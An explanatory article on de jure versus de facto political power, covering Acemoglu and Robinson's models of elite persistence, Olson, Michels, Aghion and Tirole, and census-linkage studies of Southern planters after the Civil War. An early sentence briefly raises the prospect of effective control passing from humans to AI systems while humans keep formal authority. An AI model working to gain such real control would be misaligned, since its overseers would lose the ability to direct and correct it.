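# De jure and de facto political power, and why elites often survive institutional reform

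## Two kinds of political power, and what it means for an elite to persist

De jure political power is power that formal institutions allocate, such as the right to vote, to hold an office or to sign a decision. De facto political power is power that people have regardless of the formal rules, because they are rich, armed or well organized, or control what others know. The distinction matters most in the study of reform. Governments have freed slaves, extended the vote, broken up estates and written new constitutions, yet quite often the same elite, or people much like them, still held power a generation later. A common explanation is that the reform changed who held de jure power but not who held de facto power. Some researchers on artificial intelligence now ask whether humans could keep every legal power of decision while effective control passes to AI systems.

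An elite here means a small group with far more resources or influence per person than the rest of the population. Individual studies define elites differently, for example by acreage or surname.

### Votes and canneries

The terms in their present use come largely from the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. *De Facto Political Power and Institutional Persistence* (2006) defines de jure power as the kind that constitutions and electoral systems allocate, and de facto power as the kind that comes from the ability to act collectively, or from brute force, lobbying or bribery. Their longer *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* (2008) instead traces de facto power to a group's "wealth, weapons, or ability to solve the collective action problem". The 2006 list mostly covers what people do with de facto power, while the 2008 list covers what they need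 in order to do it. The difference has some practical importance because historians can measure landholdings much more easily than bribery.

When a town council chooses the route of a new road, each councillor's vote is de jure power. The town charter gives it to her, and she loses it when her term ends. The owner of the cannery that employs a third of the town has no seat on the council. But if he mentions over dinner that he may move the plant if the road goes elsewhere, and three councillors then change their minds, he has used de facto power. A second large employer would be enough to take this power from him, without any change to the charter.

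Each kind of power can affect the other. Democracy brings freedom to organize and form parties, which can help ordinary citizens build de facto power of their own. Whoever prevails today can also rewrite the law for future elections, as Southern elites did when they used literacy tests and poll taxes to take the vote from freed slaves. According to the 2006 paper, a society's outcomes reflect the sum of both kinds of power. Acemoglu and Robinson are most interested in economic institutions, the rules and practices that govern property and labour.

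Acemoglu and Robinson needed the distinction to explain how a society can replace its institutions often and still change little. "Institutions are almost by definition persistent", according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) in its background paper to the economics prize that the two men shared with Simon Johnson. Yet particular institutions are often replaced. *The Persistence and Change of Institutions in the Americas*, a lecture by Acemoglu and Robinson, counts eight constitutions in Colombia in the nineteenth century alone, nine in Peru and eleven in Bolivia. The forced-labour systems of colonial Spanish America have also gone, and Bolivia abolished the last official one in 1952. Agricultural labour relations in much of the region nonetheless changed little after colonial rule ended. The textbook explanation of persistence is that everyone would have to switch at once,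 as with the QWERTY keyboard. That explains why one particular thing survives, but not why a country keeps its plantations through a dozen constitutions. Acemoglu and Robinson's answer is that the underlying distribution of power did not change.

### Why the few organize more easily than the many

The claim that a few people can dominate many is old. The Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca, whom Acemoglu and Robinson quote at the head of the 2008 article, thought such domination was inevitable. He wrote that each member of the majority stands alone before the whole of the organized minority, and that the minority is organized precisely because it is a minority. His argument depends on this last claim, but he gives no reason for it in the quoted lines.

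The American economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a group with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. Social scientists had mostly assumed that it would, much as a person acts on a private interest. Suppose the farmers who grow some crop would all gain from a tariff on imports. Each of them gets the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the association that lobbied for it, and his dues alone will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. A self-interested farmer therefore keeps his money. If the others reason the same way, nobody lobbies, even though they all want the tariff. This is the collective action problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of pollution. One person who pollutes less changes the air too little for anybody to notice, so governments pass laws instead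 of waiting for volunteers.

Group size strongly affects whether a person gains by contributing to a lobbying campaign. Suppose the tariff is worth $10 million in total and a campaign that would secure it costs $100,000. With ten growers, each stands to gain $1 million, so any one of them could pay for the whole campaign and come out $900,000 ahead. With a million growers, each stands to gain $10, and an equal share of the cost is ten cents, which pays for a millionth of the campaign. If the chance of success rises in proportion to the money spent, a grower who contributes ten cents gets back about a thousandth of a cent on average.

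Large groups do sometimes organize, but Olson argued that they need selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that fall on individuals according to whether they contributed. A union has such an incentive if it can make membership a condition of employment. The unemployed have none, and Olson (2008) observes in *collective action*, a dictionary entry on his theory, that they are nowhere organized. Physicians and lawyers usually organize before workers do, and skilled workers before unskilled ones. Olson concluded that collective action tends to favour the established in the aggregate, though not in every case.

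Most arguments about surviving elites rest on Olson's theory of collective action, so its limits matter. His claim about large groups became known, as Elinor Ostrom recalls, as the "zero contribution thesis". Taken literally it is too strong, since people do vote, march and join revolutions. Acemoglu and Robinson allow for this by treating citizens' capacity to organize as something that fluctuates unpredictably and surges in times of unrest. Rich groups can also have trouble organizing. A landed class of several thousand families is large by Olson's standard, and its members are also tempted to leave the effort to others. Such a class may still manage to act because, as Olson also observed, when stakes are very unequal the member with the most to gain will often do what is needed alone, so a single very large landowner can be enough.

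Ordinary people can respond by organizing too. Robert Michels, a sociologist who had belonged to the German Social Democratic Party, studied how members lose control of the organizations they form. Michels (1970), in *Oligarchy*, a reprint of passages from his *Political Parties* of 1911, calls organization "the weapon of the weak". Thousands of members cannot meet and deliberate, so they elect delegates, whom they at first control closely. The early Italian farmworkers' leagues required a four-fifths majority to elect a chief, who could not negotiate over wages without a written mandate signed by every member. As the work grows more complicated, it requires people who know law and bookkeeping. The German party opened a school in Berlin in 1906 to train them. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the movement, 49 went straight into a post in it, and 40 had to go back to manual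 labour. The officials come to know things the members do not, and they stay in their posts. Michels writes that the members' control becomes "purely fictitious" without any special change in the rules.

Michels's case involves no reform. The members keep de jure power throughout, but de facto power moves to the officials. He summed this up as "Who says organization says oligarchy", a claim known as the iron law of oligarchy. His evidence comes mostly from socialist parties and unions of one period, which is not enough to support a law. Even Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) accepts that large parties at least tend toward oligarchy, and this is the safer claim to take from his work.

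### Three senses of persistence

"The elite survived" can mean that the same families stayed on top, that the same kind of people kept holding office, or that the same policies continued. Any one of these can easily happen without the others.

Suppose six families in a valley own the land, sit on the council and keep the land tax at one per cent. A reform gives the farmhands the vote. Twenty years later schoolteachers and shopkeepers fill the council, but the six families still own the land and the tax is still one per cent. The families and the policy have persisted, while the kind of officeholder has changed. Suppose instead that bad harvests ruin the six families, and newcomers from the city buy the estates, take the council seats and leave the tax alone. Large landowners still govern and the policy is the same, but the families are different. In a third case, the grandchildren of the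 six families win every election after the reform by raising the tax to five per cent and building schools with it. That reform would look like a failure to a researcher who counted surnames and a success to one who read the council's budget.

Acemoglu and Robinson claim that policy, in the broad sense of economic institutions, persists. Usually they mean that the same elite shapes events through new channels. But in their 2006 paper they also describe a pattern, which they name after Michels, where newcomers replace the old elite, sometimes with a popular mandate, and then use the same entrenched position for their own benefit. They argue that in Bolivia, Ghana, Haiti and Zimbabwe, different groups took power in turn while the types of policy stayed surprisingly constant. Evidence that a reform or a revolution removed the old families therefore does not show that it changed how the country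 was run.

Whether an elite counts as the "same" after a reform also depends on how broadly it is described. The economic historian Gavin Wright stressed that Southern planters turned from "laborlords", whose wealth lay mainly in slaves, into landlords. Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge this change but still count the South after the Civil War as a case of persistence, because large plantations, low wages and the repression of labour all continued. Their description is defensible, but it leaves the end of legal slavery out of the comparison, and almost anything persists if it is described broadly enough. Anyone who claims continuity therefore needs to say what would have counted as change.

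### What each research design can establish

Record linkage means matching the same person or family across censuses, office lists or land registers, usually by name, age and birthplace. It is the natural way to study whether the same families stayed on top. A false match puts a stranger in the place of the real descendant, which normally makes persistence look lower. People who moved away, died or changed their names at marriage drop out of the sample, and if they fared worse than those who remained, persistence looks higher. Even perfect linkage provides little evidence about cause. If 60 per cent of the richest families kept their position through a reform, the reform lowered persistence if 90 per cent would have kept it anyway, but left the rate unchanged if 60 per cent would have.

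Difference-in-differences is meant to supply that missing comparison. Suppose school spending per child rises from 10 to 16 in counties affected by a voting reform, and from 10 to 14 in counties that were not. The estimated effect of the reform is the extra increase of 2. The design identifies a causal effect if spending in both sets of counties would have moved in parallel without the reform, which nobody can observe. Researchers check whether the two sets moved together in earlier years. That helps, but it cannot rule out that reformers chose places already about to change, or that something else affected those places at the same time. When a reform reaches the whole country on one day, there are no unaffected counties, so researchers often compare places where it affected many people with places where it affected few.

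Some laws apply only above a cut-off, such as 5,000 people for a town or 500 hectares for an estate. Towns of 4,990 and 5,010 people are likely to be alike in almost everything except the law, so a difference between towns just below and just above the line is good evidence of the law's effect. This is probably the most convincing of these designs for showing cause, but also the narrowest, because it gives no direct evidence about a city of a million. It fails if another law uses the same cut-off, or if people can choose their side of the line. A landowner who divides his estate among his sons to stay under the limit spoils the comparison, but his evasion is itself rather clear evidence of de facto power.

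Cross-country panels follow many countries over many years. The usual method compares each country with its own past, so that fixed traits such as geography or colonial history cannot drive the result, and subtracts whatever moved all countries at once. Panels can address the largest questions, including whether democracies tax more than dictatorships. Used alone, they are the weakest of these methods for establishing cause, because countries tend to democratize during wars, slumps and revolts, which themselves affect taxes. In Acemoglu and Robinson's reading, such work had produced mixed results by 2008. A related approach looks for differences between countries that arose historically for reasons unrelated to the outcome. The Academy credits the prizewinners' work on colonial institutions with finding such differences, but still considers the exact effect of institutional quality on income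 difficult to quantify.

For all four, the margin of error matters when interpreting a finding of "no effect", because an estimate of zero is uninformative if the margin also includes a large rise.

### Two readings of an unchanged outcome

Suppose the poor gained the vote and a precise estimate shows that taxes, wages and schools barely changed. The reform may have shifted real power, which the elite then worked to offset with more bribery, lobbying or violence. Or it may never have shifted much power, perhaps because landlords could see how their tenants voted or because the council had no authority over taxes.

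In a footnote to their 2008 article, Acemoglu and Robinson disagree with Casey Mulligan and Kevin Tsui about why democracies and dictatorships often pursue similar policies. As Acemoglu and Robinson describe it, Mulligan and Tsui's explanation is that de jure power does not differ significantly between the two. Acemoglu and Robinson hold that it does differ, but that changes in de facto power can offset the difference. The two explanations also imply different advice for reformers. If elites offset reforms, reformers have to reduce either elites' ability to do so or what they gain from it. If a reform barely changed de jure power in the first place, a stronger reform of the same kind might be enough. Robinson (2016) argues that institutions change when the distribution of power in society really changes. Both sides could accept this and still disagree about whether a given law had changed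 that distribution.

None of the four designs can separate the two readings by measuring only the final outcome, because both predict that it won't change. If the elite is offsetting the reform, bribes, campaign money, evictions or killings should rise afterward, and rise most where the reform took most from the elite. If the reform was hollow, nobody has a reason to do more of these things. But much of the spending is secret, and threats can work without being carried out. If tenants know that voting the wrong way means losing the farm, the landlord may never have to evict anybody, and the eviction records will look the same as if the vote had been worthless from the start.

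## How an elite can offset a reform, in formal models

A landowner who answers a voting reform with bribes may recover only part of the power he lost, or decide that regaining it is no longer worth the money. The claim that elites offset reforms therefore needs some account of what they gain from control and what influence costs them. Acemoglu and Robinson gave one in their 2008 article. In their basic model, landowners spend exactly enough to cancel the reform, but fairly small changes to the assumptions leave part of it in effect.

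### The contest

The model has an elite of M landowners and a much larger number of citizens who work for them. In each period, the country is either a democracy or a nondemocracy, and its labour market is either competitive or repressive. If the market is competitive, workers earn the full value of what they produce and landowners make no profit from them. If it is repressive, for example because workers are not allowed to leave for better pay, wages are lower and each landowner gains R.

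At the start of a period each landowner decides how much to spend on bribes, lobbying, party machines or gunmen. Call this amount θ. If all of them spend the same, then

elite's power = φ × M × θ

where φ is the power that one unit of money buys. On the other side,

citizens' power = ω + η in a democracy, and ω alone in a nondemocracy.

The random number ω stands for the citizens' fluctuating capacity to organize, and nobody knows its value when the landowners spend their money. The bonus η is the advantage that votes and offices give the citizens, so it measures de jure power. The stronger side chooses the labour rules for this period and the regime for the next. Landowners who win choose repression and nondemocracy, and citizens who win choose competitive wages and democracy. A gain next period counts for β times as much as the same gain now, where β is below one.

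Citizens can also spend money on power, but in equilibrium they spend none, for the reason Olson gave. Suppose repression moves 20 units of income each period from a thousand workers to two landowners. Each landowner gains 10, while each worker loses 0.02. A unit of money raises the chance of winning by the same small amount whoever spends it, but that increase is worth at least 500 times as much to a landowner as to a worker. Landowners keep spending until the last unit returns one unit in expected gain. At that point, a worker who spent a unit would get back about 0.002.

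A bare majority of citizens is not enough for this result, but the article's appendix gives a ratio of citizens to landowners that guarantees it. If money works equally well for both sides, repression wastes no output and there are no public goods, the ratio is 1/(1−β), or ten citizens per landowner when β is 0.9. Wasteful repression raises the ratio, because workers then lose more than landowners gain.

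### Why the landowners' odds stay the same

The landowners win if ω turns out to be smaller than their margin, meaning their own power minus any democratic bonus. That margin is φMθ in a nondemocracy and φMθ − η in a democracy. An extra unit of spending widens the margin by φ, which raises the chance of winning by φ times f, the probability density of ω at that point. (The density is high where values of ω are common and low where they are rare.) Call the prize for winning W. It consists of R now, plus β times the benefit of starting the next period in a nondemocracy instead of a democracy. Each landowner stops spending when

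φ × f(margin) × W = 1.

The prize is the same whether the country is a democracy today or not, because winning brings the same labour rules and the same regime next period. If φ is also the same, the density at the margin has to be the same, and since landowners only ever stop where the density is falling, so does the margin itself. A landowner in a democracy therefore has to make up for η:

θ in a democracy = θ in a nondemocracy + η/(φM).

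In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, democracy gives citizens η more political power. The M landowners offset this exactly by together spending η/φ more, where φ is the power they gain per unit of spending. Repression is therefore equally likely under democracy and nondemocracy, a result Acemoglu and Robinson call invariance. Labour rules still change from one period to the next as ω, the random part of the citizens' power, varies.

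In a numerical example, two families own the land, φ is 1, repression is worth 10 a period to each family, β is 0.9 and there are no public goods. ω is never below −3 and has density 0.5·exp(−0.5(ω+3)) above that point, so low values are common and high ones rare. If η is 2, each family has to spend 1 more in a democracy. This is the only difference between the regimes for them, so avoiding democracy next period is worth 1, or 0.9 in today's terms, and W is 10 + 0.9 = 10.9. The families spend until the density falls to 1/10.9, or about 0.092. With this density, the chance of losing is twice that, about 18.3 per cent, so they win about 81.7 per cent of the time in both regimes. Each spends about 0.20 in a nondemocracy and 1.20 in a democracy.

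The reform in this example leaves each of the two families 1 unit worse off and gives the workers nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that, without public goods, starting in a nondemocracy is at least as good for everyone as starting in a democracy. This conclusion does not account for other reasons people might value having a vote. They also suggest that such elite spending may help explain why many democracies have disappointing economies.

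A somewhat stronger reform slightly hurts the workers. When η rises from 1 to 2.9, the families win 82.3 per cent of the time instead of 80.9, because a larger bonus makes democracy worse for them and gives them more reason to avoid it.

This changes if η is above 3. Citizens in a democracy then defeat an elite that spends nothing, even when ω takes its lowest value, and a small first bribe would make no difference. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that the landowners may give up and democracy may become permanent. Heavy spending can still be an equilibrium, though, so the outcome may depend on what landowners expect of each other.

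The article's proof, however, checks only whether a small contribution would be worthwhile. Suppose η is 3.1 and one family spends 3.1, expecting the other to spend nothing. It wins about 78 per cent of the time and collects 10 at once, so it has no reason to give up. With these numbers, spending nothing is a family's best choice only when η reaches about 58. A strong enough democracy ends the contest, but the required strength can be far greater than the article's condition suggests.

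### What the exact offset depends on

In their shorter 2006 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson call the exact offset "special", and it does depend on some convenient assumptions. One is that the cost of influence is linear, so the hundredth bribe buys as much as the first. If landowners instead bribe the cheapest officials first, each further unit of power costs more. They buy more power in a democracy, so the last unit costs more there, and they stop before fully offsetting η.

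Invariance also requires φ to be the same in both regimes. A free press or an independent prosecutor would presumably make bribery and intimidation less effective, so the landowners would win less often in a democracy. Finally, η has to be additive, meaning that it adds the same amount to the citizens' power whatever the value of ω. If the vote helped citizens mostly in years when they were already well organized, there would be no fixed amount for the landowners to match.

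*Persistence and Dysfunctional Democracies*, a set of lecture slides by Acemoglu (2019), shows that the result still holds when landowners contribute unequal amounts. It also holds in the best arrangements that sufficiently patient landowners can sustain by punishing those who fail to contribute. But it fails if the elite needs time to restore repression after winning power, because retaking power from a democracy then brings smaller gains at first.

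The model also puts no limit on what landowners can spend. In the example, each family spends 1.20 on the next contest even though landowners earn nothing while the labour market is competitive. Acemoglu and Robinson mention, but do not develop, a version in which an extra unit of income matters less to the rich, which would link politics to inequality. The model is therefore of little use for analysing reforms that work by making the elite poorer, unless the loss also reduces R or φ.

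The more general lesson is therefore that the offset is partial, as Acemoglu and Robinson say in the 2006 working-paper version of the longer article. The model is hard to test against a single reform because it can produce no offset, a partial one or a complete one, depending on its parameters, and nobody can measure φ or η directly. Some of its implications are easier to check, such as that an elite should hold on to power more often if it is smaller or has more to gain from cheap labour.

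### Captured democracy

In the basic model, landowners who win a contest in a democracy always abolish democracy. With the numbers above, a democracy would last little more than one period on average. This resembles a country that alternates between elections and coups, not one that holds elections for decades while landowners keep getting the labour laws they want.

Acemoglu and Robinson model regimes as harder to change than policies. Landowners who narrowly beat the citizens in a democracy can set the labour rules, but they need a larger margin to abolish democracy. Citizens in a nondemocracy likewise need a larger margin to establish democracy than to change policy. The result can be a captured democracy, in which elections continue but the economic institutions are still the ones the elite prefers.

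In this model, repression can be more likely in a democracy than in a nondemocracy. In a nondemocracy, the landowners keep the regime even if they lose narrowly, so more spending does little to protect it. In a democracy, they need a large victory to change the regime, and more spending makes such a victory noticeably more likely. They therefore spend much more, which also makes them more likely to control the labour rules.

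Suppose that in the two-family example the extra margin is 3 and η is again 2. The families then get repression about 87 per cent of the time in a democracy, compared with 81 per cent in a nondemocracy. In any democratic period, they have a 43 per cent chance of abolishing democracy and a 44 per cent chance of imposing repression while democracy survives. In the remaining 13 per cent of cases, workers get competitive wages.

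In the model, workers could still want such a democracy for the public goods it supplies, such as services in their own neighbourhoods. The captured pattern requires citizens to value those goods enough. It also requires higher values of ω to be rarer than lower ones across the whole range. Without this second condition, landowners may still capture some decisions in a democracy, but no more often than in a nondemocracy.

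Acemoglu's 2019 slides describe a possible real case, from research by Siwan Anderson, Patrick François and Ashok Kotwal on village councils in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Elections there are free, with very little fraud or coercion, and citizens appear to believe that the process works. Yet landowners from the Maratha caste dominate the councils, often to the detriment of anti-poverty programmes. Marathas are more dominant where they are more numerous, which majority voting along caste lines could explain, but also where they own more land, which is closer to what the model describes. In the villages they dominate, wages are lower even though the land is more productive. However, the villages compared may differ in other ways, and Acemoglu puts a question mark after "captured democracy".

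### Which reforms would last

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a reform can be effective if democracy gives citizens a very large advantage. It can also be effective if it comes with measures that lower φ in a democracy, such as preventing local violence, or that lower R, so that landowners gain less from controlling the government.

The two-family example shows why doing several things at once may be worthwhile. The table gives the families' chance of winning under each regime when η is 2, and the long-run share of periods the country spends as a democracy.

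| Change | Families win, democracy | Families win, nondemocracy | Time spent as a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 81.7% | 18% |
| φ halved in a democracy | 68.4% | 84.2% | 19% |
| R halved in both regimes | 67.4% | 77.7% | 25% |
| Both | 45.3% | 77.7% | 33% |

If money buys only half as much influence in a democracy, workers are better off when the country is democratic. But the families then have more to fear from democracy and fight harder to prevent it, so the country is democratic barely more often than before. Halving R works better because it weakens the families' motive to spend under both regimes. In a nondemocracy they stop spending, and their 77.7 per cent is how often citizens fail to organize. The two changes together do more than the sum of their separate effects. These figures come from one set of invented numbers, and other numbers would change their size.

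Acemoglu and Robinson compare the American South after 1865 with England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when Parliament removed James II. In England, Parliament gained control over public finance, and the reforms also abolished the trading monopolies granted by the Crown. In their view, this combination shifted de facto power permanently. In the South, the vote came without a comparable change in the economy, and landowners kept many ways of controlling politics. The 2006 paper also uses the model to explain the eventual end of the Southern system. The mechanization of cotton picking lowered R, because planters needed less cheap labour, and the civil rights movement lowered φ. These readings are plausible, but they fit the model to events whose outcome was already known, and England and the South differed in many ways besides the number of reforms made at once.

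Acemoglu and Robinson's earlier theory of democratization treats formal power as much more reliable. Acemoglu (2026) sets it out in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, slides for an MIT course. An elite governs, and the citizens' only de facto power is the threat of revolution, which appears in some periods and then fades. The elite can offer redistribution while the threat lasts, but the citizens know that taxes on the rich will drop back to zero afterwards. Extending the vote solves this problem because the majority can then set taxes even after the threat has faded.

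The two theories differ mainly in what the elite can do after the reform. In the earlier one, the elite cannot buy influence over elected governments, so the vote remains effective. In the 2008 model, the elite can buy power again every period, while the citizens still have to wait for a year when circumstances favor them.

### Authority without information

De facto power can come from sources other than money and violence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, study a superior who loses control to a subordinate without any bribes or threats. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority". Their examples of the gap between the two include shareholders who have limited control over a board of directors, and top executives who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

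The superior and the subordinate in the model face several projects that look alike until someone investigates. At least one would be very bad for the superior, so without information she would rather do nothing than choose at random. With probability E she learns what every project is worth, and with probability e the subordinate does. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever he recommends. If only he is informed, he proposes the project he likes best, and she accepts because it is on average worth something to her, though usually less than her own favourite. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

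The subordinate's choice therefore stands with probability (1−E)e. Suppose he is informed 90 per cent of the time, while she has less and less time to look into things:

| Superior informed (E) | Her own choice | Subordinate's choice stands | No project | Both informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 45% | 5% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 22.5% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 85.5% | 9.5% | 4.5% |

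Her formal authority is the same in every row. The last column shows how often it matters, because her right to overrule him changes the outcome only when both are informed. When E is 0.05, giving him the formal right to decide would change at most one decision in twenty.

In the model, e would not stay at 0.9 as the superior's attention declines. The superior would overrule the subordinate less often, and the subordinate would respond by working harder to find a good project. Both changes would increase the subordinate's real authority.

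She may lose nearly all control and still suffer little harm if the subordinate wants almost the same things. Suppose her best project is worth 100 to her and his favourite is worth 60 to her on average. If E falls from 0.50 to 0.05, her expected return falls from 77 to about 56, before the cost of her own investigations. If his favourite is worth 95 to her, the return falls only from about 93 to 86.

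Aghion and Tirole derive several reasons why E might be low. A superior with many subordinates has less attention for each. An urgent decision leaves her less time to investigate before delay does more harm than a mistake would, and if she trusts the subordinate enough, she approves at once without checking. When several partners share the profit, each has less reason to look closely, though having more people looking can make up for this. A superior may even choose to be overloaded, because subordinates who know she cannot check everything have more reason to develop ideas. In the model, the best-run organization always has more people under one superior than she can easily supervise.

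This mechanism can weaken a political reform even if the old elite does nothing to resist it. A newly elected council that inherits the previous council's clerks has all the formal authority but, at first, probably a very low E. Michels's party members were in much the same position towards their officials. The council would need time, its own staff or a second source of information. Laws against bribery or a land reform would not help it.

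The superior is still in a stronger position than the citizens in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, because she can refuse any proposal. She approves proposals without checking them only if they are better for her on average than doing nothing. If she expected them to harm her, she would refuse them all, and the subordinate would get nothing either. Aghion and Tirole add that, when the subordinate can prove what he knows, she may be able to require evidence that a project is not one of the harmful ones before she approves it. Formal authority can therefore limit how far his choices depart from her interests even when she knows almost nothing about the projects.

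## What linked census records show about the planters after the Civil War

Acemoglu and Robinson's main example of an elite that outlived a reform is the planter class of the American South. Before the Civil War, white Southerners held about half of their wealth in enslaved people, and emancipation took all of that wealth without compensation. Historians have long disagreed about whether the planters kept their position. C. Vann Woodward, whose *Origins of the New South* (1951) became the standard account, thought they had not. *Wealth Shocks and Wealth Creation in the South*, a post on the blog Bacon's Rebellion, quotes his judgement that no American ruling class was ever "so completely stripped of its economic foundations". Jonathan Wiener argued in 1976 that planters in part of Alabama had kept their position about as well in the 1860s as in the 1850s.

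Wiener also questioned some of Woodward's evidence. Woodward had cited an earlier historian, Roger Shugg, who found that Northern corporations bought up Louisiana sugar plantations after the war. But Shugg found no such change of ownership on cotton plantations. Economists can now search the whole census online, which has let them follow far more families than these historians could.

### Following a family from one census to the next

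The 1850 census asked the value of each person's real estate, and the 1860 and 1870 censuses also asked about personal property, which in 1860 included enslaved people. Separate schedules in 1850 and 1860 listed slaveholders. The census stopped asking about wealth after 1870. People had no identification numbers, so a researcher has to judge whether a John Harris aged 34 in 1860 and a John Harris aged 45 in 1870 are the same man. The economists Brandon Dupont and Joshua Rosenbloom, who have linked these censuses by hand, require roughly the same name and a birth year within two years. They use birthplace to choose between candidates, and if several still fit, they record no match.

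Even a moderate number of false matches can make persistence look lower than it was. If half of the richest 5 per cent really kept their place, but one link in five leads to a stranger with a one-in-twenty chance of being that rich, the records will show 41 per cent persistence instead of 50. Missed matches make the result uncertain. If a researcher finds 40 of 100 planters and 30 of them are still rich, persistence looks like 75 per cent, but the true figure for all 100 could be anywhere from 30 to 90.

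Both problems are large in practice. Dupont and Rosenbloom (2022), in *Wealth Mobility in the United States, 1860–1870*, looked for 8,313 household heads from the 1860 census and found 1,679, or 20 per cent, in the 1870 census. Of those they found, 88 per cent had owned property in 1860, compared with 82 per cent of those they missed. They could confirm about 55 per cent of the links because a spouse or child appeared in both censuses. Some automated methods do worse. Tests on records with known answers suggest that up to 37 per cent of their links are wrong, though other researchers are more optimistic.

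Researchers who trace the planters of 1860 forward lose those who died, and the war killed about 8 per cent of white American men who were between 13 and 43 when it began. They can avoid this by starting with the rich of 1870 and looking backward, because everyone on that list survived. But the backward search shows where the rich of 1870 came from, not what became of the planters.

### Who was still rich in 1870

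Wiener found that 43 per cent of the 236 largest landholders of 1860 in five Alabama counties were still in the planter elite in 1870. The comparable figure for the 1850s, a decade without a war, was 47 per cent. Robert Tracy McKenzie later found much the same in eight Tennessee counties.

However, Wiener could search only within his five counties, so a planter who left counted as lost whether he prospered or not. Planters moved often. In Jasper County, Georgia, nearly 60 per cent of the slaveholders of 1850 had gone ten years later. Wiener's groups were also fairly small. If the 1850 group was about the same size, the data are consistent with either a fall in persistence of 13 percentage points or a rise of 5.

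For *The Impact of the Civil War on Southern Wealth Holders* (2016), published in 2018 as *The economic origins of the postwar southern elite*, Dupont and Rosenbloom searched the 1860 census nationwide for 4,419 household heads who were among the richest 5 per cent of their region in 1870. They found 43 per cent of them. Of the rich Southerners they found, 28 per cent had been in the top 5 per cent in 1860, compared with 42 per cent of the Northerners. (The text of the working paper gives higher figures, which do not match its table.) About 40 per cent of these Southerners had been between the 55th and 90th percentiles, compared with 24 per cent of the Northerners. Dupont and Rosenbloom concluded that the war decade brought much more turnover among the richest in the South than in the North.

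Part of that turnover may come from a change in who was counted. The 1860 population census left out enslaved people, while the 1870 census included them as free. Suppose a district has 100 white households in 1860, so the top 5 per cent is five households. If 60 freed families with no property join the count, the top 5 per cent becomes eight households, and three more white families enter it without overtaking anyone in wealth. Dupont and Rosenbloom avoid this problem in their 2022 study by ranking people among white household heads only. The 2016 working paper describes no such adjustment.

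The 2022 study follows a random sample of people who were household heads in 1860. Overall mobility was similar in the two regions, with 49 per cent of Northerners and 43 per cent of Southerners staying in the same wealth bracket. The study's tables imply that about 47 per cent of the richest 5 per cent of Northerners in 1860 were still in that group in 1870, compared with about 32 per cent of the richest 5 per cent of Southerners. The earlier study found a difference in the same direction, but the 2022 percentages are based on only a few dozen people in each region, so the difference could easily be chance. The regions differed less in land than in personal property, as one would expect if emancipation was the cause.

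Wiener's results conflict only partly with those of Dupont and Rosenbloom. Wiener counted land and compared the 1860s with the 1850s, while Dupont and Rosenbloom counted all property and compared the South with the North. They disagree about whether the war increased turnover among the richest Southerners, but both could be right if Southern fortunes were already less stable than Northern ones before the war. Dupont and Rosenbloom acknowledged in 2016 that settling this would take similar data for the 1850s.

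### What happened to the sons

Planters could lose a great deal of wealth and still leave their children well placed. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compares white Southern households that were equally wealthy in 1860 but held different amounts of that wealth in slaves. Suppose two families each own $20,000, the first with $15,000 in slaves and $5,000 in land, and the second with the reverse. Emancipation costs the first family $10,000 more than the second. The comparison tests whether that gap remains a generation later.

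Ager and colleagues identified slaveholders in two ways, by linking households directly to the slave schedules and by using surnames. In a county where families called Barksdale typically held many slaves and families called Bentley few, they counted a Barksdale household as likely slaveholding. According to their 2019 column on the study, the linked samples cover more than 200,000 household heads and 350,000 sons.

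According to the 2019 working paper version, white Southern household wealth fell by 38 per cent at the median and 75 per cent at the 90th percentile between 1860 and 1870. Near the 90th percentile, households with slaveholding surnames ended up with about 15 per cent less wealth than others who had been equally rich. Yet their sons had almost entirely made up the difference by 1900, and their grandsons had done so completely by 1940. The working paper had gone further, reporting that the grandsons overtook their counterparts in education and occupation.

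Ager and colleagues think that family connections are the most likely explanation. Sons of slaveholders tended to marry into other slaveholding families that had lost less than their own, and these ties probably helped them get credit and white-collar jobs. Inherited farming skill seems a weaker explanation, because the sons also recovered in towns and outside the cotton counties. They even recovered along the route of General Sherman's army, which destroyed property across Georgia and the Carolinas, and on the strip of coast where the Union briefly confiscated land. Wealthy household heads in these places had lost up to 40 per cent more than those in neighbouring counties. This suggests that land was not the only thing that kept these families wealthy, but the coastal confiscation was temporary, so it is weak evidence of what a lasting land reform would have done.

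The sons' recovery is less certain than their fathers' loss. Since the census no longer recorded wealth, Ager and colleagues had to estimate the sons' wealth from other information such as occupation. An occupational measure may treat two farmers as equals even if one owns a much larger farm, so a surviving gap could look closed. The recovery is also measured against other Southerners. By 1870 white Southerners held at least 50 per cent less wealth than Northerners who had started at the same point in the national distribution, and about a quarter of that loss still affected the sons in 1900.

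Woodward was right about how much the planters lost. Dupont and Rosenbloom also give his view some support, since they found that more than half of the richest Southerners in 1870 had been outside the top tenth in 1860. Ager and colleagues present their results as a challenge to Woodward, and the results do contradict the idea that slaveholding families lost their position permanently. But the study compares slaveholders with equally rich neighbours. If poorer men had overtaken both groups, the gap between slaveholders and their neighbours would still have closed. So the evidence does not rule out a large change in who made up the Southern upper class.

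### Slaveholding families in the Texas legislature

Elites can persist in political office as well as in wealth. Bellani, Hager and Maurer (2022), in *The Long Shadow of Slavery*, studied whether the same kind of people kept holding office. They tried to link each member of the Texas legislature from 1860 to 1900, or his father or grandfather, to a household in the 1860 census. They succeeded for about 75 per cent of the members, and the rate is this high because the state's legislative library holds biographies of many of them. They counted the 43 members they identified as Black as not coming from slaveholding families.

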